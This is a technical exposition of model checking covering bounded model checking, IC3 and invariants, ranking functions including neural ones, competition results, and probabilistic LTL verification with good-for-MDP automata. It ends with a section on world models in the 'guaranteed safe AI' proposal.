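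The starving path of the lock can be represented with k = 3, because it has four different states and loops from the last back to the second. The same violation exists with thirty processes, because the other 28 can stay idle. The SAT solver then has 60 variables for each of the four states, 240 in total, plus auxiliary variables for the formula, while the product with the two-state automaton can have up to 34 billion nodes.

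Like the search with decision diagrams, this method handles all of LTL, including X. If it finds no violation up to some k, a longer one may still exist. For a requirement of the form G p, where p contains no temporal operators, a complete answer needs k to reach the distance of the farthest reachable state. Mutual exclusion in the thirty-process lock therefore needs k = 31 and 1,920 state variables. For an arbitrary LTL formula, distances are measured in the product of the system and the automaton for the negated formula. A shortest violation consists of a shortest path to an accepting node and a shortest path back to it. It is therefore enough for k to reach the greatest distance from an initial node to any reachable node plus the greatest distance between any two nodes of which one can reach the other.

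These distances may be enormous. In the 64-bit counter, finding the violation takes more than 2^63 copies of the state. The distances are also hard to compute from the description of a system, so tools often use the longest path without a repeated state, which a SAT solver can look for directly but which can be much longer. In the two-process lock, the farthest state is three moves from the start, while the longest path without repetition has six moves. In a graph with 2^b states in which every state has a move to every other, these numbers are 1 and 2^b − 1. Bounded model checking is therefore mainly a method for finding errors, unless the tool combines it with a proof by induction.

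### Results from the Model Checking Contest

The Model Checking Contest has compared tools on Petri nets every year since 2011. According to Amat, Amparore and colleagues, in *Behind the Scene of the Model Checking Contest*, 60 people had contributed models by 2023, from areas such as hardware, network protocols, biology and mutual exclusion. Most models have parameters that set their size, so one model yields several instances. The number of instances grew from 947 in 2018 to 1,678 in 2023. Kordon, Dal Zilio and colleagues (2026), in *Model Checking Contest, Results for 2026*, count 147 models with 1,953 instances.

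The rules of the Model Checking Contest (2026) set 32 LTL formulas for each instance, in two batches of 16, and allow a tool one hour and 16 gigabytes of memory per batch. Tapaal, a tool from Aalborg University, gave correct answers for 58,135 of the 62,496 formulas, or 93.0%. Other tools may have solved a few of the rest, so at most 7.0% were left unsolved by every tool. For 2,755 formulas, Tapaal was the only competing tool with an answer.

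The next table compares this with other tasks and lists the tool that computed the most correct values in each. For the state graph, a tool has to report four numbers per instance, including the numbers of states and moves.

| Task | Tool | Correct values | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability formulas | Tapaal | 60,138 of 62,496 | 96.2% |
| LTL formulas | Tapaal | 58,135 of 62,496 | 93.0% |
| CTL formulas | Tapaal | 46,079 of 62,496 | 73.7% |
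| Size of the state graph | tedd | 5,490 of 7,812 | 70.3% |

Tools thus seem to answer many LTL formulas on systems whose states no tool counted within the hour. An LTL search can stop at the first violation, and the reductions can leave out most of the graph, whereas a state count must account for every state. The shares are rising slowly. *Model Checking Contest results for 2024* (Kordon, 2024) lists 90.71% for LTL and 68.98% for the state graph, apparently on the same basis.

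Kordon and colleagues do not give the size of the largest system solved or break down the answers by technique. The results page of the Model Checking Contest (2025) gives some indication of the sizes handled with decision diagrams, which ITS-Tools and tedd both list as a technique for computing state graphs. The organisers' software cannot represent numbers above 10^4932 and prints "+Inf" instead, so they advise readers to check the tools' own reports to find out whether the graph is really infinite. Two kilobytes of memory can be in about 10^4932 different states.

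For LTL, the two strongest tools of 2025 list these techniques, among others:

| Tool | Techniques listed for LTL |
|---|---|
| Tapaal | explicit search, stubborn sets (a form of partial-order reduction), compressed storage of states, SAT and related solvers, simplification of the net and the formula |
| ITS-Tools | decision diagrams, explicit search, partial-order reduction, SAT and related solvers, a test of whether repeating labels can change the formula's truth value |

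Both tools combine several of the methods above, so their success rates do not measure any single method.

The description of a system in the contest can itself be large. The largest instance of SupplyChain, a model new in 2026, has 130,004 places and 80,003 transitions. If each place could independently hold zero or one token, there would be 2^130,004 states.

The contest uses random formulas because, as Amat and colleagues explain, very few models come with their own properties, and developers would be tempted to tune their tools to a fixed set of formulas. The unsolved 7% therefore applies to random formulas on realistic systems, and the unsolved share could be higher or lower for requirements that engineers write.

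## Proving a property without listing the states

The reductions and compressed storage described so far still account for every reachable state in some form. A proof by induction does not need to, because it uses a formula that is true in every initial state and that no transition can make false.

### An inductive invariant for the lock

An inductive invariant for a requirement G p is a formula about single states that meets three conditions:

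- Every initial state satisfies it.
- If a state satisfies it, then so does every state one move later.
- Every state that satisfies it also satisfies p.

To prove that p holds in every reachable state, it is enough to find an inductive invariant, which is a formula that holds in every initial state, is preserved by every transition, and implies p. The first two conditions imply that the invariant holds in every reachable state, and the third then gives p. A solver can check all three by looking at one transition at a time, so the checks do not depend on the length of the system's paths.

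Suppose the lock has a variable that records whether it is free or taken. A process enters only if the lock is free and marks it as taken, and a process that leaves marks it as free. Mutual exclusion alone is not inductive here. In a state where process 1 is trying, process 2 is critical and the lock is wrongly marked as free, mutual exclusion holds, but process 1 can enter and violate it. The system never reaches this state, but mutual exclusion alone does not exclude it. Such a state is called a counterexample to induction.

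A second fact repairs the proof:

1. No two processes are critical at once.
2. If a process is critical, the lock is taken.

Both facts still hold when a process starts trying. A process can enter only when the lock is free, so by the second fact no process is critical beforehand, and only the new one is critical afterwards. By the first fact, no other process is critical when one leaves, so the second fact still holds once the lock is free.

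For n processes, the first fact consists of n(n − 1)/2 conditions, one for each pair, and the second consists of n conditions. That makes 465 conditions for thirty processes, which have 17 billion states, and 820 for forty processes, which have 23 trillion. The invariant also holds in states that the system never reaches, such as those in which the lock is taken but no process is critical. With thirty processes, there are about a billion of these. They don't invalidate the proof, because mutual exclusion holds in them too.

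### Ranking functions

An invariant can prove a safety property, whose violations can always be detected after finitely many steps. A violation of a liveness property, such as F p, can't be detected after finitely many steps, because p could still happen later. Every LTL property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, a U b is equivalent to (a W b) ∧ F b.

The usual proof of a liveness property is a ranking function, which assigns a natural number to every node of the product of the system and the automaton for the negated requirement. No move may increase the number, and every move out of an accepting node must decrease it. A path that visited accepting nodes infinitely often would decrease the number infinitely often, which is impossible, so the product has no accepting cycle.

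The previous section's program counts x down to zero and then answers. We can prove in one step that it always answers with a function that equals x + 1 during the countdown and 0 once the program has answered.

For the lock's response property with its fairness condition, let 0, 1 and 2 be the three states of the automaton for the negation, in the order in which a run passes through them. This ranking function works for n processes:

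| Automaton state | Lock | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | any | n |
| 2 | taken | 1 + number of idle processes |
| 2 | free | 0 |

In the accepting state 2, process 1 is trying and another process holds the lock. Either an idle process starts trying, which lowers the rank by one, or the holder leaves, which lowers the rank to 0, after which the automaton has no move. The proof also needs the invariant that process 1 is never idle once the automaton has left state 0. With thirty processes the rank takes only the values 0 to 30, although the product may have up to 51 billion nodes.

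### How IC3 finds an invariant

Aaron Bradley introduced IC3, also known as property-directed reachability, in 2011. It builds an inductive invariant from many small facts, called lemmas. It keeps a sequence of frames F0, F1, …, Fk. F0 describes the initial states, and each later frame Fi is a list of lemmas that hold in every state reachable within i moves.

1. IC3 checks that the initial states satisfy p.
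2. It asks a solver for a state that satisfies all the lemmas in the last frame but violates p.
3. If there is one, it asks whether some state in the frame before can move there. Any such predecessor becomes a new target one frame earlier. If this backward search reaches an initial state, IC3 has found a real violation.
4. If a target has no predecessor, IC3 adds a lemma that excludes it. It first generalises the lemma, dropping details of the target as long as the lemma remains provable, so that it excludes many other states too.
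5. When the last frame contains no more bad states, IC3 opens a new one and copies forward every lemma that one more move preserves. If two neighbouring frames become equal, their lemmas form an inductive invariant.

In the first bad state of the two-process lock, both processes are critical. No initial state can reach it in one step, so IC3 adds the lemma "not both critical" to F1. In the next round, IC3 finds the same bad state in F2. Its predecessor in F1 is the counterexample to induction above, in which process 2 is critical and the lock is marked as free. From this state IC3 derives the lemma "if process 2 is critical, the lock is taken", and a symmetric search gives the same lemma for process 1. All three lemmas can then be added to F2, which makes the two frames equal and completes the proof.

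How well this works depends on step 4. No process can be critical after a single move, so IC3 might drop too much in this step and record "process 2 is not critical" in F1. That no longer holds after two moves, so the search has to start again in the next frame.

The form of the lemmas can also be a problem. Standard IC3 writes them as clauses, which join single bits or their negations by "or". *CIll* (Su, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small circuit whose proof needs the fact r1 + r2 = r3 + r4 for four W-bit registers. This is one equation between numbers, but the number of clauses needed to express it over the register bits grows at least in proportion to 2^W.

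### Turning liveness into safety

IC3 proves only safety properties. To use it for all of LTL, a tool first forms the product of the system and the automaton for the negated formula, then reduces the search for accepting cycles to a reachability check.

The liveness-to-safety construction, which Biere, Artho and Schuppan published in 2002, adds a copy of the product node to the state. At any point, the system may store the current node in the copy, which it does only once. One extra bit records that it has done so, and another records whether the path has visited an accepting node since then. The safety property is that the path never returns to the stored node with the second bit set. If a product node takes b bits, the new state takes 2b + 2 bits.

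Claessen and Sörensson's k-liveness (2012) instead counts visits to accepting nodes and checks the safety property that the count never exceeds k. The tool tries larger and larger values of k. If the safety property holds for one of them, no path visits accepting nodes infinitely often. If the original requirement is false, the safety property fails for every k, so the tool needs a separate search for violations.

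| Thirty-process lock, fair response property | State bits |
|---|---|
| Product alone | 62 |
| With k-liveness, k = 30 | 67 |
| With the liveness-to-safety construction | 126 |

The automaton for this requirement adds two bits and the stored copy adds 62, so the reduction alone can double the size of the system's state, even for a short formula. Nested depth-first search avoids this increase, but it has to visit the nodes one by one. For the lock, the counter stays small because a path visits accepting nodes at most 30 times. For the countdown program, k would have to exceed four billion. The counter would need only 33 bits, but a tool that raised k one step at a time would never reach that value in practice.

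### Results from the hardware competition

The Hardware Model Checking Competition has compared tools on circuits since 2007. Preiner, Froleyks and Biere (2025) report the results of the 13th edition in *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025*. Each tool had one hour per task, 16 processor cores and 120 gigabytes of memory. Bit-level tasks describe a circuit with single bits, and word-level tasks describe it with numbers and, in one track, arrays as well.

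| Track | Tasks | Best tool | Proved | Violation found | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-level safety | 330 | rIC3 | 175 | 99 | 83% |
| Bit-level liveness | 264 | nuXmv | 113 | 107 | 83% |
| Word-level safety, no arrays | 330 | rIC3 | 170 | 97 | 81% |
| Word-level safety, arrays | 310 | Pono | 110 | 55 | 53% |

The tools left 46 of the bit-level safety tasks (14%) and 40 of the liveness tasks (15%) unsolved. These shares are a poor basis for comparing the difficulty of safety and liveness, because only two tools entered the liveness track and its tasks date from 2017. The organisers had also removed safety tasks that every participant solved within ten seconds, so the safety share describes difficult tasks. The organisers publish no circuit sizes, so the results cannot show how success depends on the number of state bits.

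The competition also tests whether a proof is easier to check than to find. In the bit-level safety track, a tool has to submit a certificate with every proof. Biere, Froleyks and Preiner (2025), in a short paper of the same title, describe the certificate as a circuit that simulates the original one and has an inductive property, which SAT solvers verify. The bit-level tools took 900 hours to find their answers, and checking the certificates and counterexamples took 33 hours. Nine of the 992 certificates were wrong. *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition*, an earlier study by Froleyks, Yu and colleagues, found that the certificates in the 2024 competition were compact and took little computation to verify.

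### Neural networks as ranking functions

A ranking function does not have to come from a person or a symbolic algorithm. Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Model Checking*, train a small neural network to compute it:

1. They translate the negated requirement into a Büchi automaton and run the product on random inputs, collecting individual moves.
2. They train a network that takes the circuit's registers as input and has separate weights for each automaton state. The training loss is positive whenever a sampled move raises the rank, or fails to lower it on leaving an accepting node. Training has to bring the loss to exactly zero.
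3. They round the weights to fixed-point numbers and ask a solver for any move of the product that breaks the conditions.
4. If the solver finds one, they add it to the data and train again. If none exists, the requirement holds.

One example is a buffer that alternately fills up to seven packets and empties again. For the claim that the buffer never becomes full again, the network's rank falls from 14 to 1 and is in effect the number of steps left until the buffer is full.

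They tested the method on 194 liveness tasks from ten circuit designs, with five hours per task. It solved 180, against 117 for nuXmv, 57 for ABC and 156 for the better of two commercial tools. It was faster than both nuXmv and ABC on 67% of the tasks and at least ten times faster on 34%. In all but four tasks the solver accepted the first network it received, but checking still took longer than training on 97% of the tasks. On one design, a video controller, training never reached zero loss.

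The same group later extended the method to safety. Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, in *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant*, use one network for both parts of the proof. A node belongs to the invariant if its value is at most some threshold, and inside the invariant the value is the rank. They replaced gradient descent with a solver for linear constraints over integers and ran 634 tasks:

| Type of property | Tasks | Neural method | nuXmv | rIC3 | ABC |
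|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 206 | 190 | 206 | 196 | 206 |
| Liveness | 219 | 192 | 180 | 110 | 78 |
| Both combined | 209 | 172 | 154 | 129 | 96 |

On the combined properties, it was faster than every other tool on 61% of the tasks, and at least 100 times faster on 43%. The designs are textbook circuits, many built around counters and timers, for which a simple arithmetic rank exists however wide the counter is. Two established tools solved every safety task in this set, whereas no tool solved 46 of the safety tasks at the competition, so results on this set provide little evidence about harder circuits.

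Control engineers have long used a similar kind of proof. To show that a physical system settles into equilibrium, they find a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that keeps decreasing. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) treats Lyapunov functions, ranking functions and invariants as instances of one method.

### Invariants proposed by language models

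Language models can propose invariants after reading a circuit's source code, which often reveals what the designer intended. A solver checks every proposal, so a wrong one wastes time but cannot lead to a false proof. In *Large Lemma Miners* (Peled, Kroening and colleagues, 2025), at least one of two prompting methods produced a provably correct induction argument for 90% of the medium-sized open-source designs.

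Su and colleagues give the model counterexamples to induction. It proposes additional facts, a bounded search discards those that fail within a few steps, and IC3 and a related method try to complete the proof. They tested this on three small processors, with 222 checks that instructions behave as the RISC-V standard requires. Three conventional configurations had left 76 of these unsolved after five hours each:

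| Processor | Lines of code | Unsolved before | Proved with the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERV | 1,325 | 5 | 5 |
| PicoRV32 | 2,494 | 38 | 37, and one more after the time limit |
| SERV | 3,161 | 33 | 0 |

The successful proofs needed between 2 and 44 additional facts, written in 21 to 277 lines. SERV handles one bit at a time, so an addition takes about one cycle per bit, and the shortest counterexamples can be close to 100 cycles long. The PicoRV32 checks replace multiplication and division with simpler operations, and the method failed on the original operations. The instructions forbid the model to change the design or add assumptions, and a run that does either counts as a failure, because the solver could otherwise give a correct proof about the wrong circuit.

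Fan, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-IC3*, use a language model inside IC3 to generalise the lemmas. In one of their examples, two copies of a controller must finish at the same time. Conventional IC3 learns that the first copy is not yet done, which is true only for the first step. The language model proposes that both copies are always in the same state, which is part of the final invariant. With a limit of one hour per task, the method proved 10 of 14 benchmarks, including four that none of three other tools could solve. Two of those tools solved five benchmarks each, and the third solved none. Most of the benchmarks were chosen because they are hard for conventional IC3, and each result comes from a single run. The method spent 87% of its running time waiting for the language model.

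### When no short proof exists

Some true properties probably have no short proof for even a better search method to find. Checking whether a set of parallel components satisfies G ¬accept is PSPACE-complete, even though the formula is fixed. Suppose every true property of this kind had a certificate whose length is polynomial in the length of the components' description, and a fixed polynomial-time program could check it. The problem would then be in NP. Since every problem in PSPACE reduces to it, NP would equal PSPACE, which most researchers consider very unlikely.

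This argument covers any certificate that can be checked in polynomial time. An inductive invariant is not quite such a certificate, because testing whether every move preserves it is a coNP problem. If every true property had an invariant of polynomial size, the problem would have the form "there is a short invariant that no move breaks". Problems of this form make up the class Σ₂, which would then equal PSPACE, and researchers doubt that too. The Σ₂ argument also applies to ranking functions, including neural ones.

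No such limit applies when certificate size is measured against the explicit graph. For a fixed formula, a list of the reachable product nodes with a rank for each is a certificate of size polynomial in the graph, but it can be exponentially longer than the system's description.

If NP and PSPACE differ, no AI prover can produce short, quickly checkable proofs for all true properties of concurrent systems, however capable it is. For some systems the shortest proof in any fixed format is too long to write down. But the result leaves several possibilities open:

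- It concerns the worst case. Every system that engineers build could have a short proof, and the PicoRV32 proofs of at most a few hundred lines are encouraging examples.
- A short proof may exist and be hard to find. This is where a stronger prover helps, as the four benchmarks that only Agentic-IC3 solved suggest.
- It concerns written proofs. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that a prover can convince a polynomial-time checker of any true PSPACE statement if the checker may ask random questions and accept a tiny chance of error. The prover may need exponential time for its answers, however, and a record of the exchange need not convince anyone else.

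## Probabilistic systems, where the formula costs more

An ordinary model checker reports a violation as soon as it finds one bad path, however unlikely that path is. But many systems involve chance. Protocols make random choices, sensors give noisy readings, and a world model of an uncertain environment usually predicts probabilities. For such systems, it is more useful to ask how likely a path is to satisfy the formula.

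### Chance and choice

A Markov chain is a transition system in which every move has a probability, and the probabilities of the moves out of each state add up to 1. If every possible move of the two-process lock is equally likely, a path visits all eight states infinitely often with probability 1. The starving path still exists, but the paths that starve process 1 have total probability 0. The response property G(t1 → F c1) therefore holds with probability 1 without a fairness condition.

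A Markov decision process adds choice. In each state a scheduler, also called a strategy or policy, picks an action, and the next state is then drawn at random according to that action's probabilities. The scheduler may represent the timing of parallel processes, an opponent, or a controller an engineer wants to design. If the scheduler decides which process of the lock moves next, it can produce the starving path every time, so in the worst case the response property holds with probability 0.

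To verify a requirement φ, a tool computes the smallest probability of φ over all schedulers. This equals 1 minus the largest probability of ¬φ.

### Markov chains: a single exponential

The basic complexity results come from *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification* (Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, 1995), which covers both kinds of system. Its algorithm for Markov chains removes the temporal operators from the formula one at a time, starting with the innermost, and changes the chain to compensate for each removal. It uses no automaton.

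Take the lock with equally likely moves and the formula ¬c2 U c1, "process 1 gets the lock before process 2 does". The algorithm first sorts the states:

- In (C,I) and (C,T) the formula holds with probability 1.
- In (I,C) and (T,C) it holds with probability 0.
- In the other four states the outcome is open. A system of linear equations gives the probabilities: 1/2 for (I,I), 3/4 for (T,I), 1/4 for (I,T) and 1/2 for (T,T).

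The algorithm then replaces the until formula with a new proposition r and splits each of the four open states into two copies, one where r is true and one where it is false. It adjusts the probabilities so that the until formula holds with probability 1 from the copy with r and with probability 0 from the copy without it. In the original chain, process 1 enters at the next move from (T,I) with probability 1/2. This probability becomes 2/3 in the copy with r and 0 in the copy without r. The new chain has 12 states, and its paths have the same probabilities as before if r is ignored.

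Removing each operator at most doubles the chain. When none is left, the formula depends only on the first state, and its probability is the sum of the initial probabilities of the states that satisfy it. To check only whether the probability equals 1, the algorithm can ignore the transition probabilities and work on the graph alone, in time proportional to |M| · 2^|φ|. Computing the exact probability also takes time exponential in the formula, but polynomial instead of linear in the system, because the algorithm must solve equations.

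### Why guessing fails

The usual approach for decision processes is to combine the system with an automaton, but an ordinary Büchi automaton can give wrong answers. For example, the two-state automaton for F G a has to guess when to move to its accepting state. An ordinary search looks for one good path, so it can assume that the automaton moves at the right moment. In a decision process, the scheduler is the obvious candidate to make this choice, but it must do so as the path unfolds, without knowing the future.

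In a system with a single state where a holds, every path satisfies F G a, so the smallest probability of satisfying it is 1. But a scheduler that minimizes this probability and also controls the automaton can keep the automaton in its initial state forever, and the tool would then report 0.

The computed largest probability of F G a is correct. A path of a finite system almost surely ends up in a set of states that it never leaves and visits infinitely often. A scheduler that maximizes the probability of F G a can wait until the path has settled in a set where a always holds, and move the automaton then. This suggests computing the smallest probability through the negation, G F ¬a, whose automaton is deterministic.

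That remedy is not enough for the negated deadline F(p ∧ X^20 ¬q) from earlier, with its 22-state automaton. Suppose p holds at the first two positions, and each of the two answers due 20 steps later is missing with probability 1/2, independently of the other. The formula then holds with probability 3/4. The automaton can follow only one p, and the scheduler must choose which one before either answer is due, so the product gives 1/2. A deterministic automaton gives the right value but needs more than a million states.

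The error can be as large as 1. *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) gives an automaton that accepts every word over two letters but has to guess each letter in advance. If a fair coin produces the letters, the automaton guesses all of them correctly with probability 0, although the correct probability of acceptance is 1.

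A deterministic automaton has no nondeterministic choices to resolve. Since F G a has no deterministic Büchi automaton, tools use a deterministic Rabin automaton. Its acceptance condition is a list of pairs of sets of states, and a run is accepting if, for some pair, it visits the first set only finitely often and the second infinitely often. For F G a, two states are enough, one for when the last letter contained a and one for when it did not. A run is accepting if it visits the second state only finitely often.

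### The second exponential

Translating a formula into a nondeterministic automaton can cause an exponential increase in size, and making the automaton deterministic can cause another. The standard way to make it deterministic is to track all the states it could be in, and N states have 2^N subsets. Since N can already be exponential in the size of the formula, the deterministic automaton can be doubly exponential.

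*Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata for Linear Temporal Logic*, by Sickert, Esparza and colleagues, gives a family of formulas that shows why so much memory may be necessary. The path contains a list of n-bit words followed by a single word that must be on the list, and this pattern repeats forever. A nondeterministic automaton guesses which word will follow the list and remembers only that one, so about 160 states are enough for n = 5. An automaton that cannot guess has to remember the set of all words on the list, and there are 2^(2^n) such sets, or about 4.3 billion for n = 5.

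The formula has length of order n². In the earlier comparison of exponents, a formula added at most a constant number of state bits per subformula. This one adds 2^n bits, or 32 for n = 5 and 1,024 for n = 10.

A clever algorithm might still avoid building such an automaton, but Courcoubetis and Yannakakis prove that no algorithm can avoid the double exponential in the worst case. They start from a Turing machine with 2^n tape cells on which two players take turns to choose the next step, and they turn its computation into a game between the scheduler and chance:

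1. The scheduler writes down the current configuration cell by cell, each with its n-bit number.
2. Chance picks a random cell number, and the scheduler has to repeat the content of that cell.
3. The scheduler chooses the machine's next step if it is the first player's turn, and chance chooses if it is the second's.
4. The scheduler writes down the next configuration, and chance tests it at one random cell.
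5. If the machine accepts, the game starts again. If it rejects, the path gets stuck.

The formula requires the scheduler to pass every test and the game to restart infinitely often. It only compares n-bit numbers and the contents of single cells, so its length is proportional to n, as is the size of the system. The scheduler writes each configuration before it knows which cell will be tested at random. If the first player can force the machine to accept, an honest scheduler satisfies the formula on every path. Otherwise, whatever the scheduler does, each round fails with at least some fixed positive probability, so the formula holds with probability 0.

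Such machines with exponential memory decide exactly the problems in 2EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in doubly exponential time. The problem is therefore 2EXPTIME-complete:

| System | Time in the system | Time in the formula | Combined complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition system: does every path satisfy φ? | linear | exponential | PSPACE-complete |
| Markov chain: is the probability 1? | linear | exponential | PSPACE-complete |
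| Decision process: is it 1 under every scheduler? | quadratic | doubly exponential | 2EXPTIME-complete |

For the first two rows, exponential time has been shown necessary only under unproved assumptions, whereas the double exponential in the last row is proved necessary outright. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis still remark that programs tend to be large and specifications short, which is the usual argument for tolerating running times that grow quickly with formula length. That argument has to justify more here, because a formula of moderate length can increase the running time far more.

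Reactive synthesis from LTL is also 2EXPTIME-complete, as Pnueli and Rosner showed in 1989. A controller has to respond to each input before it sees the next, so it cannot guess either. *The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)* (2022), which covers the competitions from 2018 to 2021, reports that, despite this worst case, more tools solved more benchmarks every year.

### Limit-deterministic automata

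An automaton for a decision process can be partly nondeterministic. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton has two parts. The first may be nondeterministic but contains no accepting transitions. The second is deterministic, and a run that enters it never leaves. The two-state automaton for F G a is an example.

Sickert and colleagues published a direct translation from LTL to such automata in 2016. Like the algorithm of Gerth and colleagues, it first pushes negations inwards. The resulting automaton works as follows:

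1. The first part keeps track of the formula that the rest of the path has to satisfy. If the formula is F(t1 ∧ G ¬c1) and the letter contains t1 but not c1, the rest has to satisfy G ¬c1 ∨ F(t1 ∧ G ¬c1).
2. At some point the run jumps to the second part. With the jump it guesses which subformulas of the form G ψ are true from now on. This is the only kind of guess.
3. The second part replaces the chosen subformulas by "true" and all other G subformulas by "false", and checks that what remains of the formula comes true. In the example, choosing G ¬c1 leaves nothing to check.
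4. A deterministic monitor checks each chosen G ψ. It works on one batch of obligations while new ones wait in a second batch, and it takes an accepting transition whenever it completes a batch. For G(t1 → F c1), an obligation is a request by process 1 that still needs an answer.

The scheduler can make the guess without knowing the future. Once the path has settled in a set of states that it keeps visiting, that set determines, with probability 1, whether each G subformula holds from then on or never will. The scheduler can safely delay the guess because the first part accurately tracks what the path still has to satisfy. This gives the correct maximum probability for every finite decision process.

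This translation is doubly exponential in the worst case, and the formulas about lists of words show that any translation to limit-deterministic automata must be. Formulas in which no U occurs inside a G have limit-deterministic automata of singly exponential size, a result that Sickert and colleagues credit to earlier work. Deterministic Rabin automata for these formulas can still be doubly exponential. The lock's response property belongs to this fragment, but more than half of the 67 distinct formulas that Blahoudek and colleagues collected from BEEM and the pattern catalogue do not.

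For their measurements they allowed each translator five minutes and four gigabytes per formula. The table compares their limit-deterministic automata with those of two translators to Rabin automata:

| Formula | Limit-deterministic | Rabinizer | ltl2dstar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two strong fairness conditions | 5 | 13 | 4,385 |
| Three strong fairness conditions | 9 | 198 | ran out of resources |
| (G F a) U XXXX b | 16 | 9 | 12 |
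| (G F a) U G((G F b) U XX c) | 28 | 33 | 109,839 |
| 359 formulas, total | 9,518 | 10,616 | 382,350 |

The totals leave out two formulas for each of the first two translators and one for ltl2dstar. The advantage is largest for fairness conditions and deeply nested formulas, and a Rabin automaton can be smaller when the nesting is light. The average of about 27 states is well above the 3.7 that Spot reached with nondeterministic automata, but the Spot test used different formulas, and this set includes random ones.

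### Harmless guesses

Hahn and colleagues call an automaton good for MDPs if letting the scheduler make the automaton's choices gives the correct maximum probability in every finite decision process. Limit-deterministic automata with the properties just described qualify, but so do others. Hahn and colleagues construct "slim" automata, which have at most two successors for each state and letter. This helps a learning algorithm that has to try the choices one by one.

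They also prove that a reduction preserves the property if the smaller automaton can match the larger one step by step, so tools can use many existing methods for merging states. The worst case stays doubly exponential, because a smaller automaton for every formula would contradict the hardness result.

Weinhuber, De Giacomo and colleagues (2025) shrink such automata further in *Good-for-MDP State Reduction for Stochastic LTL Planning*. For a protocol that has to receive an acknowledgement within eight steps, their method reduces an automaton from 261 states to 21. It does not always help. For one pattern that combines reachability with fairness, the automaton grows from 137 states to 138 because the reduced version adds an explicit dead state.

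They also give a direct construction for requirements of the form G F φ, where a finite stretch of the path is enough to make φ true. An example is G F(a ∧ X^n b), "infinitely often, b follows a after exactly n steps". Their automaton guesses an a, counts n steps and checks for b, and it can restart at any time. For n = 10 it has 11 states, while two general translations produce automata with 514 and 1,024 states after reduction.

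A wrong guess does no harm here, because the pattern has to recur forever and the automaton gets infinitely many more chances. With F(p ∧ X^20 ¬q), however, the p that the automaton ignores may be the only one followed by ¬q 20 steps later. In general, the direct construction is singly exponential rather than doubly exponential.

Unambiguous automata are another way to keep the guesses for Markov chains. An automaton is unambiguous if no word has more than one accepting run. The construction from atoms has this property, because an accepting run has to label each position with exactly the subformulas true there. Different guesses therefore never accept the same path, so a tool can add their probabilities without counting any path twice.

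*Markov Chains and Unambiguous Automata* (2016) proves that the probability that a Markov chain generates a word accepted by an unambiguous automaton can be computed in time polynomial in the sizes of the chain and the automaton, whereas the problem is PSPACE-complete for arbitrary nondeterministic automata. *Efficient Analysis of Unambiguous Automata Using Matrix Semigroup Techniques* (2019) gives a faster algorithm. The method does not carry over to Markov decision processes, because the correct transition in an unambiguous automaton may still depend on later input.

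### How many states the tools handle

After building the product, a tool still has to compute probabilities. Linear programming does this in polynomial time, but value iteration scales much better in practice. It gives every state a number and repeatedly replaces that number with the weighted average of the successors' numbers, using the best action if there is a choice. According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), systems with more than "a few million states" remain out of reach even with value iteration, because they require too much time and memory.

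The lock has 2.6 million states with 18 processes. If the limit is five million product nodes, a twenty-state automaton allows only 14 processes.

Disk storage raises the limit. In *Explicit Model Checking of Very Large MDP using Partitioning and Secondary Storage*, Hartmanns and Hermanns (2015) analysed decision processes with up to 3.5 billion states, about the size of a lock with 27 or 28 processes. They checked reachability and expected costs, so no LTL automaton enlarged the system.

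Comparisons of the two best-known tools, PRISM and Storm, count solved tasks rather than states. In *A storm is Coming* (2017), Storm solved 361 of 380 benchmark tasks and PRISM solved 346. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) reports that PRISM could then check LTL and Storm could not. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024), the report on the 2023 tool competition, lists LTL among the more advanced properties that many applications need but earlier editions had not focused on.

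Both tools can store systems as decision diagrams, which sometimes handle far larger state spaces. The non-probabilistic record of more than 10^20 states, for the pipelined circuit of 1990, also depended on regular structure. A diagram for a set needs only two results, member and non-member, but a diagram for probabilities needs one for every distinct value. If most states have different probabilities, the diagram can share little between them.

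Without such compression, a probabilistic check also does more work per state. An ordinary search of the thirty-process lock takes almost five hours at a million states per second. Each round of value iteration takes that long, so a thousand rounds would take 199 days.

Deciding how many rounds to run is a separate problem. Hensel and colleagues point out that most tools use a stopping criterion that does not guarantee the requested precision. Storm can instead approach the answer from above and below at once, which takes slightly more time. *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves that, after some preprocessing, a sub-exponential number of updates is enough for Markov chains, and leaves the question open for Markov decision processes.

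An ordinary search can also stop at the first counterexample, but a probabilistic violation may consist of infinitely many paths, each with a tiny probability. Some newer algorithms sample paths and explore only the states that affect the answer most. On some models, they obtain tight bounds from a small fraction of the state space.

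## How many states a world model has

Some researchers want to use formal verification to give guarantees about advanced AI systems. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call an AI system guaranteed safe if three components together provide a quantitative guarantee about its behaviour:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its environment.
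- A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier shows that the AI system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. It may produce a proof, or an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

In model checking terms, the AI system acting inside the world model is the transition system, or a probabilistic version of one, and the specification is the formula. Dalrymple and colleagues mention probabilistic temporal logic as one possible specification language. They use "safety" in a broad sense, so a specification may also include liveness properties.

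### Which world models the proposal envisages

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test against scientific models |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited |
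| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws |
| 5 | None. The specification has to hold in every possible world |

At any level, the model has to cover all future effects that matter for the specification. Where feasible, it should overestimate what can happen, as the abstractions described earlier do.

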